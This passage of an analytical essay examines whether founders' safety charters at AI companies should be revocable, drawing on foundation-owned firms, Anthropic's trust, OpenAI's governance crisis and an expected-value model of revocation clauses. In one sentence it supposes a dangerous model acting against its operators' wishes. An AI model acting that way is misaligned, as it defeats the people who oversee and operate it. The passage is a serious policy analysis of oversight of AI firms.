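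The gap is large, but foundation ownership need not explain all of it, because founders usually give companies to foundations after the companies have succeeded. Suppose that 100 companies start, 30 still exist after 20 years, and 10 after 40. If founders transfer companies only at age 20, a third of the transferred companies will reach 40 even if the foundations do nothing to help them survive, because the 70 that failed earlier could not be transferred. A fair comparison must therefore begin with companies of the same age. Even then, founders may choose foundations for the companies with the best products or the most cash, and accounts only partly show these strengths.

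Survival can also be a misleading measure. If a rival buys a healthy company and absorbs it, the company disappears from the records, although its owners may have done very well. Foundations seldom sell, so their companies rarely disappear this way. So some of the difference in survival may show only that the founder's restraint on selling works.

Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, in "The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms" (2021), found that companies performed better when there was more distance between them and their foundations, for example when different people sat on the two boards. If that result applied to OpenAI, it would count against letting nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. But the finding is about commercial performance, and nobody has shown that distance also helps a foundation protect a mission that costs money.

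### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Two publicly traded companies show that outside investors and a controlling foundation or trust can coexist for a long time. A trust created by the chocolate maker Milton Hershey holds about 80% of the votes in the Hershey Company and supports a school for poor children. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. The people who run the trust and the foundation choose their own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do.

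Fried and Reiter argue that these examples should not reassure investors in AI firms. The Hershey trustees need dividends to pay for the school, so their duty requires them to care about the company's profits. Three of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's four objectives involve giving money to research and good causes, and the fourth is to provide a stable basis for the company's business. These founders' missions depend on profit, whereas a guardian who delays a dangerous model directly reduces it.

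That explanation is convincing but incomplete, because a shared interest in dividends did not prevent a serious conflict at Hershey. In 2002 the trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling stake and spread the school's money over other investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because he feared it would harm the local community, and the trustees gave up. In "Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control", the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) found that the share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell back to $65 after it was abandoned. They estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth.

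The trustees who wanted to sell were Hershey's successors, and they believed they were serving his school. A living official stopped them on behalf of the company's employees. Hershey's arrangement therefore survived because a politician found it useful, and the school may have been poorer as a result.

### What a handful of cases can show

Fried and Reiter classify only two firms, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, as having guardians whom investors had no power to remove. They put Anthropic in a different group because, on their reading, a large enough majority of shareholders could end its trust. The arrangements at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI both broke down in public, but two cases are too few to show much about how often such arrangements fail. If each had a 50% chance of breaking down, both would do so a quarter of the time. If each had a 20% chance, both would do so once in 25 times.

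Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when it is judged. A researcher writing in 2020 could have counted Ben & Jerry's as a success, after twenty years of growth and no public battle with its owner. Public failures are also easier to find than successes that happen in private. If a guardian persuades managers to drop a dangerous project before anyone outside hears of it, researchers can't count the harm prevented. A board chosen by investors might also have dismissed Altman and then brought him back under pressure from the staff.

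A few cases are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. At Ben & Jerry's, the owner got around the company's guardians by using rights and money it already controlled, and later new bylaws whose legality is still in dispute. At OpenAI, the staff got around the guardians just by threatening to leave. Neither Unilever nor OpenAI's employees had a revocation clause to use, but its absence did not protect the guardians.

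## Whether revocability is a fair concession or a loophole

Founders can't stop later owners or staff from fighting a charter, but they can decide whether to give those successors a lawful way to end it. Some people see a revocation clause as a fair concession to successors, who will know things the founders did not. Others see it as a loophole that lets successors drop the mission as soon as it becomes expensive. They disagree partly because "moral force" can mean at least three things.

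### What moral force can mean

Take again a charter that requires outside tests of each new model unless the holders of 75% of the votes repeal the rule. The rule gives the chief executive a reason to wait for the testers even when she would rather not. It also protects people whom a dangerous model might hurt, most of whom have never heard of the company. A hospital may also have relied on the rule when it built its patient records around the company's models, and it could fairly complain if the rule were repealed overnight.

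The owners' power to repeal the rule does not remove the chief executive's reason to obey it. A town council can abolish a parking charge at its next meeting, but drivers owe the charge until it does, and abolishing it would not excuse anyone who had already failed to pay. Nearly all statutes can be repealed, and few people think this entitles them to ignore the law.

Thomas Hobbes gave a reason to doubt that the same is true of charters. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that a person bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. This would apply to a sole owner who could remove the testing rule by signing a form, but not to a chief executive who needs the owners' votes or an investor with 5% of the shares. The owners can release the company together, but only by winning a vote. Revocability therefore removes the reason to comply only when the people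 under a rule can end it immediately, without anyone else's agreement.

It may even strengthen that reason, because successors who could repeal a rule have less cause to complain that the founders imposed it. But the power to repeal also makes the public less safe, since the owners may repeal a rule that was working. The hospital's claim depends on what the company told it. If the terms of repeal were public, the hospital relied on a rule it knew could end. The company then owes it fair notice and perhaps help in moving to another supplier, but it need not keep the rule forever. The hospital has a much stronger complaint if the company advertised the rule and kept the terms of repeal secret.

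An easily revoked charter can therefore have a good claim to successors' obedience while doing little for the public. An irrevocable charter can do a lot for the public but have a weak claim to that obedience. People who call revocability a concession are usually thinking of the successors, and people who call it a loophole are usually thinking of the public.

### The case for a concession

Founders' expectations go out of date quickly in this industry. When Anthropic set up its trust in 2023, its certificate entitled the trust to a third board seat in May 2027 or once the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Fried and Reiter note that in February 2026 the company raised $30 billion in a single round. The founders had allowed up to four years for a milestone the company reached much sooner. The timetable still worked because it included a funding threshold as well as a date,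 but people can only draft for possibilities they foresee.

Beliefs about safety can become outdated just as fast. A founder who expects his company to be years ahead of its rivals may reasonably think that pausing its work would keep a dangerous capability out of the world. If five rivals catch up, the same pause may achieve very little.

However, a successor who knows more about models may still be a worse judge of whether to release one, because she profits from the release. A surgeon paid for each operation knows far more than his patient about whether the patient needs one, but the patient is still wise to ask another surgeon. The argument from knowledge is a good reason to let somebody revise the founders' rules, but a weak reason for that somebody to be the owners.

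Fried and Reiter defend revocability as a check on how guardians behave. Nobody can measure how much a guardian has benefited humanity, so a company can't pay guardians by results, and guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody. Critics usually expect such people to do too little, but Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much, as they believe happened at Ben & Jerry's. If a large majority of shareholders can dismiss the guardians, the guardians will avoid anything that majority strongly opposes. "I expect the guardians will back off," Fried told Gioino. He added that founders should imagine later guardians who are less congenial than the ones they chose.

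Fried and Reiter also doubt that shareholders would misuse their power to dismiss the guardians. They think a large majority is unlikely to oppose the guardians strongly when humanity is in danger. Even if it did, it might not dismiss them, for fear of public criticism or government intervention. The guardians whom shareholders dismissed would mostly be those who were being unreasonable, so the threat of dismissal would mostly deter unreasonable behaviour.

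Anthropic's record gives this theory little support. Fried and Reiter ask why the company has had no public breakdown like OpenAI's. They suggest its youth, the people in charge, the trust's limited powers and the threat of dismissal as possible reasons, but admit that they don't know. Their confidence that the threat helps comes from reasoning about incentives.

That reasoning has a gap, because shareholders can agree with the guardians about the danger and still be better off without them. Suppose a delay costs shareholders $20 billion and removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the public $5 trillion and destroy the company, which is worth $1.5 trillion. On average, the delay saves the public $50 billion but saves shareholders only $15 billion, which is $5 billion less than it costs them. Shareholders who also own the rest of the stock market through index funds would share in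 the wider damage and so have more reason to accept the delay, but fund managers usually cast their votes.

Only a disaster that killed everybody would fully align the two groups' interests. In that case, thezvi jokes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Fried and Reiter's reassurance is therefore more convincing about extinction than about a disaster that most shareholders would survive.

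They were also writing before Anthropic's listing, which on thezvi's reading moved the power to dismiss the trustees from shareholders in general to the founders and employees. Lichtenberg points out that a founder can keep a say in the controlling vote after giving away 98% of his shares, so some of these people may have little money at stake. But according to Anthropic's prospectus, two of the founders are the company's chief executive and president. If the trustees moderate their demands to please the founders, they will be deferring to people they are supposed to supervise.

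### The case that it is a loophole

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test of Anthropic's commitments to come when the public benefit "becomes costly", Boston 25 News reported. Critics of revocation clauses expect the people with the votes to keep a rule requiring outside tests while the tests cost little. Because those people also bear the cost, the critics think they are most likely to repeal the rule when the tests become expensive, which is the situation it was written for.

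But people often keep expensive rules they could repeal. Voters could get rid of most taxes but seldom do. Companies sometimes even take on new duties. The software company Veeva Systems went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a public benefit corporation eight years later.

A revocable rule also forces people who want to abandon it to do so openly. Under the testing rule, a chief executive who could otherwise skip the tests and tell nobody has to persuade the holders of 75% of the votes to drop them. Employees, journalists and regulators will probably hear about it and have time to object, so the rule can give outsiders a useful warning even if the owners are certain to repeal it.

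Threats give no such warning. Zach Stein-Perlman argued on his blog, AI Lab Watch, that shareholders' power over Anthropic's trust could restrain the trustees even if nobody ever used it. For instance, the trustees might want directors who will delay a new model, and hear privately that investors could probably find enough votes to abolish the trust. If the trustees insist, they may lose their say in this decision and every later one, so they choose directors less likely to delay the model. Since the shareholders never meet or vote, outsiders can't tell whether the trustees changed their minds or gave in.

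Fried and Reiter describe the same retreat but approve of it, because they expect the guardians to give up mostly unreasonable demands. AI Lab Watch worries that the guardians will give up reasonable ones. Fried and Reiter partly share this worry, saying that the power of dismissal makes guardians more likely to do too little.

The trustees do have some bargaining power, because dismissing them would bring bad publicity and might lead some employees to resign. If investors expect a dismissal to cost them $10 billion, the trustees can insist on safety measures that cost up to about that much. For more expensive measures, they depend on the investors' goodwill. Trustees whom investors can dismiss may therefore protect the public well when protection is fairly cheap, but Anthropic created its trust for extreme events, when protection is likely to be very expensive.

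This is a serious objection to letting the restrained party revoke the charter alone, but a weaker one to revocability in general. AI Lab Watch itself suggested that some other group might need to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate. An irrevocable charter would not end threats either, since staff could still threaten to leave, as OpenAI's directors found.

### The people nobody asked

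Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" and that the company's efforts to reduce those risks might not succeed, the Los Angeles Times reported. Investors could read this and decide not to buy. Everyone else faces the same danger, but neither the founders nor the investors asked whether they would accept it.

The dead-hand objection treats a charter as a dispute between the dead and the living, which leaves out the living outsiders it protects. Suppose the founder of a chemical works forbade it to store chlorine next to the village school, and the new owners object that a dead man has no right to decide where they put their tanks. The parents of the schoolchildren are alive too, and the rule protects their children from the owners. The principle that the earth belongs to the living therefore supports the parents'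 claim as much as the owners'.

The objection therefore mainly protects the freedom of owners and managers to decide without the founders' restrictions. That freedom has some value, since people usually run things better when they can use their own judgement. But the freedom to run a business doesn't include a right to endanger strangers, so the successors can't defeat a safety clause just by pointing out that its author has gone.

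But founders can't simply claim to speak for the public. The public did not choose Anthropic's trustees and can't vote to remove them. Fried and Reiter call guardians of this kind "agents without principals". The public also includes people who would benefit from faster progress, such as patients waiting for a drug that a better model might help find. No founder asked them whether they would accept a delay. The danger to the public is a good reason to have some protection, but it doesn't show that the founders' chosen guardians should provide it forever.

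Successors can reply that people who want protection should get it through public law. A legislature can require tests at every company, and voters can replace the legislators if the rules turn out badly. One company's charter doesn't bind its rivals. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two firms would do society little good, because other firms would rush to take up any profitable projects the guardians stopped. Anthropic makes a similar point about itself. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the whole industry does.

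This is a powerful reply where adequate laws exist. But Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders thought AI companies did not yet face such laws. Fried and Reiter also accept that governments have only a limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology. Company law does not fill the gap. Under Delaware's statute, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. No legislature represents everyone at risk either, since a farmer in Kenya, for example, has no vote in Delaware or California.

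Legislators sometimes pass no law because they have decided that none is needed, but they may also be divided, busy or under pressure from the companies themselves. A successor therefore can't assume that the lack of a law reflects a decision against one. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik complained that the regulation proposed by the big AI firms amounted to self-regulation. A company can't fairly tell the public to rely on the law while it lobbies to keep the law weak. The appeal to public law is therefore a better reason to end a charter's constraint after an adequate law is in place than before.

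### A pledge that its authors withdrew

Anthropic's founders have also loosened a restraint of their own, a pledge made in a policy rather than the charter. The company used to pause work on a model it might have to classify as dangerous. In February 2026 it said it would stop doing this if a competitor had released a comparable or better model, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter quote.

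The same founders were leading the company when it made the pledge and when they withdrew it, so nobody could defend the withdrawal as a new generation freeing itself from the dead hand. It was much closer to Hobbes's case of a person bound only to himself.

The change may have corrected a mistake. If criminals can already misuse a rival's model, keeping a similar one off the market will hardly slow them down. But if the danger is that a model will act against its operators' wishes, releasing a second dangerous model adds to the risk of disaster, whatever the rival has done. It was also easy to foresee that rivals might catch up. A promise to pause matters most when the company would lose its position by pausing, and the new policy no longer requires a pause in many of those cases.

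Either way, Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition, the pressure that founders fear will corrupt their successors. This makes it harder for founders to present themselves as the reliable party, but gives them a better argument for putting a promise in the charter, where they would need other people's agreement to break it. It also shows that the reliance argument isn't specific to promises made by the dead, since an engineer who joined the company because of the pledge has the same complaint whether the founders or their successors withdrew it.

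### A test for a revocation clause

A rough calculation can show when revocability does more good than harm. Let *p* be the chance that a constraint has become mistaken, and *t* the chance that it is still sound but has become costly. In the remaining cases it is sound and cheap, and the calculation assumes that nobody tries to remove it. Let *a* be the chance that the revoking party ends the constraint if it is mistaken, and *b* the chance that it does so if the constraint is sound but costly. Ending a mistaken constraint brings a gain *G*, and ending a sound one brings a loss *L*. Compared with a constraint that nobody can revoke, the clause helps if

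p·a·G > t·b·L

The numbers below are invented. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.5, the constraint is more likely to be sound but costly than mistaken. With G = 10 and L = 20, losing a sound constraint does twice as much harm as losing a mistaken one does good.

| | Shareholders decide alone | Shareholders also need independent consent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending a mistaken constraint (*a*) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
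| Chance of ending a sound but costly one (*b*) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Expected gain (p·a·G) | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected loss (t·b·L) | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Net effect | −1.4 | +0.7 |

A clause that lets shareholders alone revoke a founder's constraints does more harm than good, even though they revoke mistaken constraints far more often than sound ones. Requiring independent consent makes them slower to correct mistakes, but it prevents enough bad repeals to make the clause worth having.

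Rearranging the condition shows that the clause helps if *a*/*b* is greater than *tL*/*pG*, which is 5 with these numbers. The ratio *a*/*b* is about 2.7 when the shareholders decide alone and 12 when independent consent is also required. Whoever decides on revocation therefore has to be good at distinguishing mistaken constraints from sound ones, and making the clause harder to use does not achieve that. If a higher threshold halved both *a* and *b* for the shareholders, the net effect would improve from −1.4 to −0.7, which is still harmful. Halving both under independent consent would halve the benefit.

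The answer can also change as a charter ages. If the founders' beliefs go out of date and *p* rises to 0.4, the shareholders' clause just passes, by 3.2 to 3.0. If models also become more powerful and *L* doubles, the clause fails, by 3.2 to 6.0. Anthropic let the threshold for overruling its trust rise over time, which assumed that the growing danger would matter more than the founders' beliefs going out of date. Someone more worried about the founders' foresight would let the threshold fall.

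The calculation adds gains and losses together regardless of who receives them, although the shareholders may collect most of *G* while the public suffers most of *L*. It treats both kinds of error as equally final, but owners who wrongly keep a rule can remove it next year, and nobody can undo a catastrophe. It also leaves out the possibility that guardians give in to threats without a vote, in which case the public can lose a sound constraint even when *b* is zero.

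The chances in the table have to cover the whole life of the clause, because a yearly risk adds up. If there is a 5% chance of a bad repeal each year, the chance of one within ten years is about 40%. People who disagree about a constraint will also disagree about *p* and *t*, so the calculation can't settle their argument, but it may help them see which number they disagree about.

Finally, the test measures only good and bad results. A follower of Jefferson could accept every number and still say that 70% of the owners have a right to make their own mistakes. That position is reasonable when the mistakes harm the owners, but much less so when they harm people outside the company.

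### Ways to design the clause

Founders have several ways to help successors remove mistaken constraints without making sound ones easy to abandon.

| Design | If the constraint is mistaken | If it is sound but costly |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | Lapses even if nobody organises a repeal | Lapses too, unless supporters win a renewal |
| Delay | Continues for some months longer | Survives a panic, but not lasting opposition |
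| Outside consent | Ends if the outsiders agree | Survives if the outsiders resist pressure |
| Published reasons | Owners can see more easily that it is mistaken | Owners may feel embarrassed to remove it, but still can |
| Easier to tighten than to loosen | Is hard to remove, like any later additions | Survives unless opposition is very broad |

A sunset clause comes closest to what Jefferson wanted, but it helps successors only if it takes effect while they still have something important to decide. The sunset on the Anthropic founders' special vote depends on their departure, which thezvi expects well after the company anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI advances beyond human prediction or control.

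Founders could have a rule expire when their reason for it no longer applies. If they require outside tests because no law does, the requirement could end once a public regulator has the power to examine models and stop their release. Successors would then be free of the rule when the public had better protection. Someone independent would have to certify that the regulator really had these powers, or the company might drop the requirement after the first weak statute.

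Delays work best against temporary temptations. An owner who wants to skip the tests because a rival has just released a model gains little from a repeal that takes effect in six months, when the rival's lead may have disappeared. But a delay can be dangerous in an emergency. A rule requiring outside testing before any change to a model might hold up an urgent security repair, so an independent body should be able to waive the waiting period for that purpose.

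Requiring outside consent for repeal deals most directly with the loophole complaint, because it takes the final decision away from people who would profit from repeal. It also gives the founders less control over their successors than an irrevocable rule does. The successors can't act alone, but they can try to persuade the living people whose consent they need.

Much depends on who these people are and what they can find out. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trustees may ask the company for any information they reasonably need, but that the company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly excessive effort. In October 2026 the four trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like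 these may be hard to bully, but they may still have to rely on the company's engineers to tell them whether a test has become useless.

Guardians also shouldn't have the only say over their own abolition, because they may want to keep their positions. Trustees could reasonably decide whether to release the company from a testing rule, while a court or public official decided whether to dissolve the trust. But officials can be persuaded too. Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement if the company's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. Their answer would be good evidence of whether requiring outside consent still constrains a company when a great deal of money depends on the decision.

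Publication takes little effort and helps with both complaints. AI Lab Watch wanted Anthropic to publish the trust's terms and announce any later change to them. loops argued that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models. Founders could go further and publish what evidence would persuade them that a rule was mistaken. If they wrote that outside tests should end after finding nothing in fifty consecutive models, a successor who reached that number would know that the founders themselves had supported ending the tests. Trustees could also have to report each time they gave up a demand after someone threatened to remove them, which would make such threats riskier. But people can publish a bad reason and go ahead anyway, and announcing its new policy on pauses did not stop Anthropic from adopting it.

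Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen suit risks that grow as models become more powerful. A simple majority might be able to add a new test, while removing one would take 75% of the vote. This protects the public against gradual drift, but it repeats the unfairness that successors complain about, since making a rule takes fewer votes than ending it. It also lets every temporary majority bind later owners as the founders did. After ten years the company could have ten extra rules that most of its owners want to remove but can't.

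Founders can avoid most of this by entrenching only the original protections and letting owners remove later additions by the same kind of vote that adopted them. For emergencies, founders could let the guardians immediately impose an extra restriction that lapses after 60 days unless the directors or an outside body renew it. The guardians could then stop a dangerous release without first persuading the owners, and a mistaken stop would delay the release by two months.
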